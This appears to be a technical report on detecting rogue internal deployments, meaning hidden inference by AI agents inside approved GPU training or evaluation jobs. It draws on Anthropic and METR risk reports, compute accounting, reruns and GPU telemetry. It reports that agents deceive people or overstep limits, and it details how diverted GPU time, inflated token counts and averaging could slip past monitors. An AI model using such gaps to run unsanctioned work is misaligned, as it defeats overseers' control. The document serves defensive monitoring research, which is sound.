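Relying on staff makes some sense where GPUs are scarce, because a team waiting for hardware has a reason to ask why a server is busy when no job is assigned to it. If the server belongs to an approved job, though, the scheduler's records already explain why it is busy. A colleague would have to suspect that the tax-law project did not need all of its 100 GPU-hours, and few people outside the project could judge that. Someone on the project might notice that the job was running slowly, unless the agent that wrote the job was also checking its progress.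 Anthropic's "weak" rating therefore seems fair for a rogue deployment in general and perhaps generous for one inside an approved job.

The case for monitoring transcripts is somewhat stronger. Anthropic notes that most agents are not told which offline monitoring is in place and are bad at guessing, so some attempts would fail. The company thinks it somewhat likely that the monitoring would catch at least one attempt before a persistent deployment led to further harm. It makes an exception for attacks that do their damage quickly, such as stealing weights or tampering with the monitoring itself.

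The coverage of that monitoring was uneven when Anthropic described it in August. According to rud.is, one monitor checked all of the extended reasoning from common agent programs. Another checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools. About 50 transcripts a week reached human reviewers. These monitors cover traffic that passes through Anthropic's own services, so their best chance to detect a private copy of a model would be when an agent writes the code to launch it. They would not cover the text that the copy then produced on a job's GPUs.

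In its April report, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In its August report, it raised the rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). rud.is adds that the company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating as a precaution.

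The list in the August report now has eight entries and still includes persistent rogue internal deployment. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* (2026), reconstructs why Anthropic expects to stop most reversible harms in time. In this argument, a misbehaving model would probably make several attempts, many of them where monitoring applies, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would respond. Anthropic treats rogue deployments separately, as a possible route to irreversible harm, and argues that it would probably stop those before they did damage too.

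The cluster incident casts doubt on the second step in that chain, because the sub-agents were working on very sensitive hardware that the monitoring did not cover. The first step is also doubtful for small deployments, because an agent that needs only one hour of sampling inside one job may not need a second attempt. The blogger thezvi makes a related objection to the argument about rogue deployments. A deployment that meets Anthropic's demanding definition would probably be noticed, but thezvi sees an obvious catch, presumably that smaller deployments fall outside the definition.

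### METR's estimate of what agents could hide

METR, which is independent of the developers, examined the same risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models.

METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) summarises the conclusions. Agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR defines this as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which is closer to unsanctioned inference than Shlegeris's definition, which is based on missing safeguards. But the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority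 effort to shut it down.

METR reached the first conclusion partly because agents could already complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. Agents also routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR's definition of overstepping includes using resources the agent was not meant to have. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Like Anthropic, METR found much better evidence that agents were motivated by the task than that they had wider ambitions.

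The second conclusion is based on the agents' limitations. They were notably weaker at stealth and at predicting what an adversary would do. They also needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor reasoning to read.

METR tested that last point at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent three weeks playing a misbehaving model and managed to disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors can read their reasoning. That protection applies only to agents the monitors cover, and they did not cover the sub-agents on Anthropic's sensitive cluster.

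METR's reassurance about detection applies to large rogue deployments at companies that are already looking for one. It does not extend to an hour of extra sampling on a few GPUs at a company with no reason to investigate. The findings also describe agents as of March 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and nearly nine months have passed since its assessment ended.

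## Comparing a job's reported work with the compute it used

A training job reports how many steps it has run and how many tokens it has processed. The scheduler separately records how many GPUs the job held and for how long. Compute accounting compares these records to check whether the reported work accounts for the GPU time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version for whole datacenters, in which the operator adds up its declared and verified work and compares the total with what its chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the operator cannot have hidden a large training run.

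For a single job, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the job's reported tokens and steps, the size of its model and the length of its training texts.
2. Estimate the GPU time that this work needs.
3. Subtract the estimate from the GPU time in the scheduler's records.
4. Investigate the remainder, called unexplained compute, if it is larger than normal variation.

### Converting tokens into GPU time

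Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per weight per token. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2ND. For a 70-billion-weight model, that means about 420 billion operations per token in training and 140 billion in inference.

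GPUs rarely get close to their peak speed, so an auditor also needs the job's model FLOP utilisation (MFU). A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and MFU is the share of the GPUs' peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak operations per second of one GPU)

The GPU-seconds a job should have needed equal 6ND divided by the product of one GPU's peak speed and the expected MFU. The expected MFU has to come from other runs or a separate test. If the auditor calculates it from the run in question, the estimate always equals the GPU time used, so the comparison can't reveal unexplained time.

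### A worked example

Suppose 64 GPUs run for 10 hours (640 GPU-hours) to train a dense 70-billion-weight model, which uses all its weights for every token. Each GPU can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, the peak for NVIDIA's H100 at a common 16-bit precision. The expected MFU is 40%.

- The GPUs could perform 64 × 989 trillion × 36,000 seconds, or about 2.28 × 10²¹ operations.
- At 40% MFU, about 9.1 × 10²⁰ of those operations go into training.
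- At 420 billion operations per token, the job should process about 2.2 billion tokens.

If other work takes 32 of the job's 640 GPU-hours (5%), the job processes about 2.06 billion tokens and its apparent MFU falls from 40% to 38%. An auditor who expects 40% MFU calculates that those tokens need only 608 GPU-hours and finds 32 unaccounted for, but one who expects 38% finds no discrepancy.

At an assumed 500 output tokens per GPU per second, the 32 GPU-hours would yield about 58 million tokens. That rate is cautious compared with benchmark results. NVIDIA reported that its B200 chip generated 11,264 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B, a model of the same size, and that this was 3.7 times the speed of an H100. An H100 therefore generated about 3,000 tokens per second, which would yield nearly 350 million tokens in the same time. Benchmark entries use highly tuned software and answer many requests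 at once, so a process that worked through a few requests in sequence would be much slower. Software also improves, and AIwire (2025) reported that H100 throughput on this benchmark rose 1.5-fold in a year. Even 58 million tokens would be enough for 58,000 agent actions of 1,000 tokens each.

The diverted work takes 5% of the GPU time, but its 58 million tokens require only about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1% of the training run's total. An auditor therefore has to compare GPU time as well as operations.

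### Where the formulas fail

The 6ND formula underestimates the compute used on long texts because it leaves out most of the operations in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accounts for these by adding 12 × the number of layers × the model's width × the text length for each token. For a 70-billion-weight model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this adds about 8% to the operations at 4,096 tokens and 61% at 32,768. At 32,768 tokens, an auditor who used 6ND alone would calculate an MFU of 25% when the true figure was 40%, and would find about 38% of the GPU time unexplained.

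The average text length isn't enough to correct this. Attention over one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times the computation of attention over 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, found that batch times in a long-text job at ByteDance rose in proportion to the sum of the squared text lengths. The attention term can also be negligible. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves it out because attention within separate documents accounted for only about 2% of the operations in pretraining.

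**Sparse models.** A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so N must count only those weights. Training software can miscount the operations. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA job on 288 GPUs that reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips indicated 26%. The model compressed its data before passing it to the experts, but the software counted operations as though it had not. Correcting the formula lowered the reported MFU to 18%. An overstated count makes a job look more efficient than it is, and an error of this size could hide a diversion much larger than 5%.

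**Recomputation.** Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6ND to about 8ND, so the usual formula omits a quarter of the arithmetic, even though it is legitimate work. In another job that Pedersen and colleagues examined, counting recomputation raised the reported MFU from 26% to 33%, close to the 34% from the chip counters.

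**Memory-limited generation.** For each token a dense model writes, the GPUs must read all of its weights from memory, which is 140 gigabytes for the 70-billion-weight model. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so eight of them can write a single answer at no more than about 190 tokens per second. That uses about 0.3% of their peak arithmetic speed. Generating many answers together is much more efficient, because each read of the weights then produces a token for every answer.

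For generation, 2ND therefore gives the minimum arithmetic but is a poor guide to the time required. The reinforcement-learning job described earlier, with about 205 million rollout tokens, would need 114 GPU-hours at 500 tokens per GPU per second but only 19 at 3,000. An auditor would need a rate measured with the same model, hardware and batch sizes.

### Whether a 5% loss would stand out

Legitimate jobs differ in MFU by much more than two percentage points. Pedersen and colleagues found an average MFU of 25.1%, with a spread of 10.9 points, across 608 training jobs that one NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. At 25% MFU, the job in the worked example would process only about 1.4 billion tokens.

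The table shows how many runs an auditor would need to examine if each run lost 5% of its time. The average shortfall must be three times its expected random error. The calculation assumes that the reported spreads are standard deviations, that the auditor already knows the normal average, and that the runs vary independently.

| Jobs measured by Pedersen and colleagues | MFU and spread | Drop from a 5% loss | Runs needed |
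|---|---|---|---|
| All 608 jobs | 25.1% ± 10.9 | 1.3 points | About 680 |
| 144 jobs on 512 GPUs | 23.9% ± 5.6 | 1.2 points | About 200 |
| 52 jobs on 64 GPUs | 23.6% ± 2.5 | 1.2 points | About 40 |
| 11 jobs on 736 GPUs | 24.2% ± 0.4 | 1.2 points | 1 |
| 9 jobs on 5,888 GPUs | 13.6% ± 0.1 | 0.7 points | 1 |

The jobs in the last two rows were probably near-copies, since their MFUs are so similar. A company that repeats a run with the same code, data and hardware can therefore notice a 5% loss in a single job. For an ordinary job on 64 GPUs, that loss would be about half the normal spread, so nobody would have a good reason to investigate it. Averaging over 40 runs would help only if most of them contained hidden work, so it would not reveal an agent that diverted GPU time once.

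Idle time and delays also exceed 5% in many honest jobs. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 GPUs on an academic cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, GPUs with a program loaded were almost inactive 19.7% of the time. The share for training jobs was about 13%. These figures include only pauses of at least five seconds, so the true shares are probably higher.

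Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 pretraining jobs from early 2024, each using at least 128 GPUs. They estimated that waiting for slow workers wasted 10.4% of the allocated GPU-hours, and that 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they would have without such delays. Simple mistakes can waste even more. Pedersen and colleagues found a job on 256 GPUs with a debugging option left on, and removing it raised GPU utilisation 2.5-fold.

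A job's own history gives a better comparison. In the slow jobs that Lin and colleagues examined, 90% of steps were at most 6% slower than the job's overall pace. A single step that took 5% longer would therefore be normal, but a 5% increase in the average of several hundred steps would be unusual if the texts and settings had not changed. This comparison works only if the hidden work starts or stops partway through the run, because otherwise there is no unaffected period to compare with. Slow steps after restarts also complicate the average. The Beam model's pretraining ran at 21% MFU once it had settled, but averaged 18% with those steps included.

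This comparison is even less informative for reinforcement learning jobs. GPUs often sit idle until the longest rollouts finish, so low model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is normal, and unsanctioned inference run only during that idle time might not lower MFU at all.

An auditor would need much more precise compute estimates here than regulators have accepted. According to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*, European guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate training compute from either GPU use or the model's design, with an error of up to 30%. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that developers must keep records of their method. These estimates are used to determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold, so a 30% error is often harmless. In the 640-GPU-hour example,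 a 30% error would amount to 192 GPU-hours.

### Rerunning a segment on trusted machines

A company can create its own baseline by rerunning part of a job. The job has to save checkpoints of its weights at regular intervals and record its settings, random seeds and the order of its data. After the job finishes, an auditor randomly chooses two consecutive checkpoints and loads the first on machines that the job's author cannot access. The auditor then repeats the training steps between them and compares the time taken and the resulting weights with those of the original run.

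*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives three reasons why an outside inspector cannot simply repeat a whole training run. The developer would probably refuse to reveal its data and weights, the rerun would use as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would make the two runs diverge. Inside one company, the first problem mostly disappears, and rerunning only a few segments avoids most of the extra compute.

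Rerunning a job also reproduces many innocent delays. In Lin and colleagues' study, common causes of slow jobs included uneven division of the model between GPUs and uneven text lengths. A rerun with the same data and the same division would be slow for the same reasons. Faulty machines explained more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the slow jobs. The auditor should still use the same number and type of GPUs, placed equally close together on the network, because *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says random placement on a 512-GPU cluster can make a job two to three times slower.

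The auditor's trusted version of the job must perform only the declared training steps, using code that someone other than the job's author wrote or closely reviewed. This is hard to arrange when an agent wrote the whole training program. If the auditor reruns the original script instead, any hidden sampling in it will run again and the times will match.

Suppose the auditor divides the 10-hour job into 100 segments of six minutes and reruns five of them. The reruns use 32 GPU-hours, as much as the suspected diversion. If the hidden work slowed every segment by 5%, any of the five reruns could reveal it. If it took up five whole segments and no others, the auditor would have only a 23% chance of choosing at least one of them. In that case, the duration of each segment in the job's history would be more useful, because a segment that made no progress for six minutes is easy to see.

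Two runs of the same job will take slightly different times even when neither hides any inference, so the auditor must first measure the usual variation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that the energy used per operation differed by 2–3% between A100 GPUs of the same model. If running times vary by a similar amount, a rerun would reveal a 5% slowdown but not a 1% slowdown.

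### Checking outputs despite numerical noise

Even when nobody has cheated, rerunning a training job usually doesn't produce identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on the type of GPU and on how the software divides the work. These small differences grow over many training steps.

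*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that developers keep a record of their training so that a verifier could rerun parts of it and accept small differences. It was meant to prove who had trained a model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that others found ways to forge such proofs because the verifier must tolerate some errors. In its own method, the trainer supplies extra information that lets an auditor using a different type of GPU remove the effects of rounding. *Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of the calculations so that honest trainers get identical results. A referee then compares the work of several trainers, at least one of whom must be honest. A company could meet that condition by doing one of the runs itself.

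Retraining every segment would take too much compute, so *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combines retraining with checks that need less, such as looking for sudden changes in the loss or unusually large changes in the weights. These checks could help find extra training on undeclared data, but a separate process that only sampled from the model would not change the loss or the weights.

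Similar checks exist for the text that a model generates. Each token depends on those before it, so one rounding difference can change the rest of an answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, gave 80 different answers. *Vosti* (2026) traces such differences to the GPU calculations and to the serving software, which groups requests differently as they arrive and finish. *LLM-42* (2026) found that tokens rarely mismatch, but that answers diverge after the first mismatch.

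Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by checking each token against the original text preceding it. The sampler gives every possible next token a score, adds random numbers generated from a recorded seed, and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same model and seed feeds the finished answer back in and repeats the calculation at each position. If the token with the highest total differs from the recorded one, the verifier uses the gap between their totals to judge whether rounding could explain the difference. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched.

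The verifier can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also points out. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

The tests covered three models with deliberately introduced errors. They measured success by AUC with false alarms limited to 1%, where 1 means perfect separation of honest and altered outputs and 0.5 means chance. Within 300 tokens, the method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting a smaller change, compression of only the model's working memory, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model running on several types of GPU, the method's standard version could not reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the model chose its tokens. Using the same hardware and software for the original run and the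 check solved that problem, and a company can usually arrange this for its own jobs.

A second method from the same work compares compact records of the model's internal calculations. It detected the 4-bit model within two tokens. However, the job has to save those records, and they do not show whether the sampler chose the tokens correctly. A company could instead make generation repeatable. *MarginGate* (2026) did this for two models by rechecking 15–19% of the generation steps, but only with random choice switched off.

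A compressed model can produce the same number of tokens as the full model in less time. If a job used a compressed model but was reported as using the full one, the estimate of its GPU time would be too high, and the excess could hide other work. Checking a random sample of saved rollouts would probably reveal a compressed model. It would be less likely to reveal a few altered answers, because the method tests a batch of thousands of tokens as a whole.

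### Why correct outputs leave room for extra work

Matching outputs show that the reported work took place, but other work may also have run. In the worked example, the job could process all of its 2.06 billion tokens correctly, save the right weights, and still use 32 GPU-hours to answer private questions. Network records have a similar limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data that enters and leaves a datacenter, so that a separate cluster can later replay the declared work. The paper notes that this makes it harder to take the results of hidden work out of the datacenter but does not directly prevent the work.

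Comparing running times helps, but extra work does not always delay a job by as long as the work takes. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a second process that trained a model on GPU capacity that the declared inference left spare. The declared answers could still all be correct.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could fail to rule out. If the declared work runs at 40% model FLOP utilization (MFU), at most 60% of the machine's peak arithmetic capacity is left for hidden work in the same number format, and memory and network delays may make much of that unusable. A faster number format fits more operations into the same time, so hidden work that uses one can even exceed the machine's normal capacity. The energy measured by the meter also limits the hidden work, but the verifier does not know exactly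 how much energy the declared operations should have used.

In the worst case for an A100, a verifier who knew only the power use and the declared number format could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's normal capacity. In an actual test, hidden work equal to 0.41 of capacity did not raise the total energy above what honest work could have used. Rerunning the declared work lowered the upper limit on hidden work to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed. Without the clock speed, the limit stayed near 1. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the machine's idle power lowered the limit to 0.059.

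The sampling in the worked example would fit within even the lowest of these limits, because generation is limited by memory and would use only about 0.35% of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity. The limits assume an opponent who controls the whole machine, which a single job normally doesn't, and they are based only on total energy. GPU activity patterns, covered in the next section, may still show that a second kind of work is running.

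### Which figures the job controls

Research on international agreements usually treats the datacenter's operator as the party that might cheat. Here, the operator is the company, so an audit can rely more on figures from the company's own scheduler, storage and network than on figures reported by the code inside the job.

| Figure | Usual source | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs held, start and end times | Scheduler | None needed if the job cannot alter the records |
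| Tokens and training steps | The job | Storage reads, network traffic and reruns |
| Model size | The job | Size of the saved checkpoint |
| MFU | The job's training software | Recalculation from checked tokens and scheduler times |
| Rollout tokens generated | The job | Counts from a sampler outside the job's control |

Many jobs report too little for this comparison. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed NVIDIA's clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported MFU, because each training program needed code to calculate it.

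An agent that writes a training script also writes the code that counts its tokens. To make an MFU of 38% look like 40% in the example, the agent would have to report about 110 million tokens that the job never processed. Storage logs can provide a rough check, since the job should read about 9 gigabytes of data for 2.2 billion tokens at four bytes each. However, a job that keeps data in memory or reuses it will read less, and reading the data doesn't prove that the job trained on it.

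Network traffic gives a separate record of training steps. GPUs on different nodes exchange their results at regular points during training, and *LLMPrism* (2025) uses records from network switches to reconstruct a job's timeline without changing its code. A company could compare the number of steps in that timeline with the number in the job's own log. For a job on a single node, such as the tax-law fine-tuning job, most of the traffic between GPUs never reaches a switch.

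Rerunning a segment tests the reported steps more directly. If the job claimed training that it did not do, the trusted rerun should produce weights that differ from the saved checkpoint by more than rounding can explain. Comparing weights therefore guards against an inflated token count, while comparing run times guards against extra work done alongside an honestly reported count. Neither comparison helps much with rollouts unless the job keeps the generated text. If the company runs the sampler as a separate service, that service could count every token, including those the job never reports.

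## What GPU counters and power readings can show

GPUs contain hardware counters that measure how busy each part of the chip is. Management software on the node reads these counters without relying on the job's code, so it records the job's GPU activity even if the job misreports its tokens. From that record, a monitor can often tell whether a GPU was training a model, reading prompts or generating text, but not who the text was for.

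### What the management tools record

NVIDIA's DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) runs on each node with administrator rights. According to NVIDIA's *Profiling*, the guide to its counters, DCGM can measure:

- **Processor activity:** the share of time in which the GPU's processors have at least one group of threads loaded.
- **Tensor activity:** the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, are busy.
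- **Memory activity:** the share of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's memory. In practice this peaks at about 80%.
- **Traffic:** the bytes per second over NVLink, which connects GPUs directly, and over PCIe, which connects each GPU to the rest of the node.

A GPU can show nearly full processor activity while doing very little arithmetic, because threads waiting for memory count as active. Tensor and memory activity are better indicators of the kind of work the GPU is doing.

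A more basic interface called NVML reports memory use, power draw, temperature and clock speeds. Power is a poor measure of how many operations a chip has performed. As Kimpson and colleagues explain, the energy per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage. Changes in power over time are more useful for identifying the type of work.

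DCGM takes a reading every second by default and can take ten per second. However, the program that exports its readings to a cluster's monitoring system collects them only every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used one-minute samples for four weeks of production monitoring at RWTH Aachen University. An investigator may therefore find much coarser records than the hardware can provide. Cluster software can also group the readings by job, as NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes for its Run:ai product, so an investigator can match them to an approval.

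NVIDIA describes DCGM's overhead as low but gives no figure. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that reading nine NVML values once a second did not measurably slow a job. Detailed profilers slow jobs far more. The same paper cites an overhead of 1,200–5,300% for a method that uses NVIDIA's Nsight Compute to examine individual GPU operations, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. Continuous monitoring therefore has to use averages, and DCGM's averages do not identify the operation or line of code behind a reading.

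The detailed profilers that researchers use for their own work can conflict with DCGM. The usual fix is to pause DCGM's profiling, which leaves blank values for every GPU that the same DCGM process monitors. A monitor should record these blanks as missing evidence, because they could otherwise be mistaken for a period of low activity. Wassermann and colleagues observed no such conflict with the alternative NVIDIA interface they used.

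### Why training, reading and generating look different

The main difference is how much arithmetic a GPU does for each byte it reads from memory. At the peak speeds given in the previous section, an H100 can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the GPU does one operation per byte read for each token in the batch. Memory bandwidth therefore limits speed when a batch has fewer than about 295 tokens, and arithmetic throughput limits it when the batch is larger.

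During prompt processing, a model reads all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a 2,000-token prompt allows about 2,000 operations per byte of weights. This keeps the arithmetic units busy. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) puts GPU power in this phase at 80–90% of the chip's rated maximum.

During generation, each answer advances one token at a time. If the GPU generates 32 answers together, it processes 32 tokens each time it reads the weights and can use at most 11% of its peak arithmetic speed. Power is typically 40–60% of the maximum. A larger batch uses the arithmetic units better, but the GPU must also read stored results for all the earlier tokens in each answer. Different answers can't normally share those reads, so memory bandwidth often still limits generation in large batches.

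Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this contrast on A100s in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*. The processors were much busier during prompt processing, and memory bandwidth was used more heavily during generation. On a related chip, *AIMeter* (2025) recorded peak power nearly 90 watts higher for prompt processing than for generation.

A training step processes thousands of tokens together, so its forward and backward passes keep the GPUs' arithmetic units busy. The GPUs then exchange the gradients used to update the weights, and the arithmetic units sit idle during any part of this exchange that does not overlap with computation. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights, which involves a lot of reading and writing to memory but little arithmetic.

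The GPUs in a training job all go through each step together, so power rises and falls regularly. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) estimates that the compute-heavy part takes up 55–80% of each cycle. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that power in large clusters can fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second at the end of a step.

| Work | Tensor activity | Memory activity | Traffic between GPUs | Power |
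|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | High, with regular pauses | Moderate, then high during the weight update | A burst at every step | High, with regular dips |
| Prompt processing | High | Moderate | Present if the model is split across GPUs | 80–90% of maximum |
| Generation | Low | High | Small, frequent exchanges if the model is split | 40–60% of maximum |

Real inference often falls between the last two rows. Serving software adds new requests to a batch while older ones are still generating, so a GPU may do both kinds of work at once. The balance also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-weight model write 128 tokens per answer, processing the prompt took longer than generating the answer once prompts exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A job that reads long documents and returns one-word verdicts would therefore look much more like the forward pass of training than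 ordinary text generation.

Rahman and Tajdari measured this overlap in 286 inference set-ups, many of them chosen as difficult cases. In 35% of these, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. A monitor that used only this ratio would often be wrong, so it also needs to track how the readings change over time.

### Classifying jobs from their readings

In an early public test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released GPU readings from 3,430 labelled jobs that trained neural networks on a research cluster at MIT. The task was to identify, from one minute of data, which of 26 network designs a job was using. The best method, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), was right 93% of the time when the minute came from the middle of the job. The best result for the first minute was 83%, perhaps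 because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Every job in the dataset was a training job, so the challenge did not test whether GPU readings can distinguish training from inference.

Rahman and Tajdari tested this with 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their random forest classifier used patterns in the nine NVML values over 30 seconds, and it misclassified about 3% of the periods without training as training. It also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. The researchers then tried to disguise training with 20 families of methods, each time testing the classifier on a family left out of its training data. It did worst when the person hiding the training could inspect an earlier version of the classifier. In one such family, it detected only 43% of the training.

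In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe took 10 million readings a second, though most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. The disguises they tested made training 28–69% slower than ordinary full fine-tuning.

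| Study | Data | What the method distinguishes | Accuracy | Unseen cases | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one cluster | 26 network designs | Up to 93% | New runs of known designs | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs, 9 GPU models | Training from everything else | 98.2% | 97.6% on undisguised new workloads; at least 99.4% on new GPU models | 43–87% for the hardest new disguises |
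| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings, 17 AI models, one GPU | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% | All test models were new | At least 99% for three new disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |

The two 2026 studies are good evidence that training and inference leave different traces. But both were designed to verify limits on training, so they tested for training hidden inside permitted inference. Neither tested the reverse case of unsanctioned inference hidden in a training job. Short stretches of generation may be harder to identify there, since they lack the weight update that both people and classifiers readily recognize.

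A company monitoring its own cluster also needs an external probe less than an outside inspector does, because a job without administrator rights normally can't change what DCGM reports. For cases where neither the node nor the GPU's built-in readings can be trusted, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measuring how long test computations take and how they use memory.

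Power readings from outside the GPU can show activity that the GPU's own readings miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and found that the rest of the machine drew about 70–80 watts during ordinary GPU work. It drew 180–230 watts during some of the disguised runs because the disguise kept the main processor busy.

### Detecting miners on research clusters

Research clusters had an earlier reason to classify GPU work, which was to catch cryptocurrency mining. In *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated HPC Machines*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent neural networks, which process readings in sequence, to distinguish illicit programs from authorised ones. The networks were more than 95% accurate on three generations of GPU machines. PNNL (2020), the US national laboratory where some of the researchers worked, described mining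 and password cracking as targets. The signals included how much data moved from the main processor to the GPU and how much power the GPU's memory used.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) instead used hardware performance counters (the "HPC" of the title) on the main processor. They looked for mining's core algorithms rather than particular programs, and covered every currency that the ten largest mining pools handled at the time.

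RWTH Aachen's monitoring guide *Misuse* suggests raising an alarm when a job makes heavy use of instructions that cryptocurrency mining needs but research rarely does. It warns that legitimate software may use the same instructions, and suggests exempting known users and programs or combining the instruction counter with other signals.

Clemson University's security team considered collecting data on running processes, memory and network traffic. That data would not have explained why the supercomputer was running so hard, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

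None of these methods is easy to adapt to hidden inference. A rule that detects matrix multiplication would flag every AI job in the cluster.

### The same signal in three jobs

Suppose a pretraining job runs on eight nodes, and one of them spends three minutes generating text for an undeclared purpose. That node's tensor activity should fall while its memory activity stays high. Training normally requires all the nodes to finish each step together, so the other seven would soon be idle, waiting for it. This pattern would be unusual for a pretraining job, though a fault on the busy node could produce something similar. The monitor would also have to allow for the job's declared tests.

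Long periods of generation are normal in a reinforcement-learning job, and the GPU does the same kind of calculations whether the model is answering a question about company tax or writing an agent's private plan. If the sampler answers a few thousand extra questions, the generation phase may last slightly longer or the batches may be slightly fuller, but neither change would stand out when rollout length varies from step to step.

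In an evaluation job, the readings are no better at revealing extra questions, but they are much better at revealing undeclared training, because a job approved only for evaluation should not show the regular rhythm of training. The 2026 studies tested a similar situation, so their accuracy figures are most relevant here.

### Averaging, sharing and ordinary code changes

Averaged readings are more likely to reveal hidden work when it runs in long bursts. Suppose training keeps the tensor cores 60% busy and generation keeps them 5% busy. Three minutes of uninterrupted generation would produce about 180 one-second readings near 5%, which a monitor could hardly miss. If the same work were spread evenly over an hour in slices much shorter than a second, each reading would fall only from 60% to about 57%, a drop that ordinary changes in the data could easily cause.

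Averaging power readings can also hide the repeating cycle of training steps. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for a cycle of about one step per second in simulated power readings for a whole datacentre. Its method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, but it needed at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. DCGM's default of one reading a second would be too slow for it. The method also responds to any other equipment with a similar cycle.

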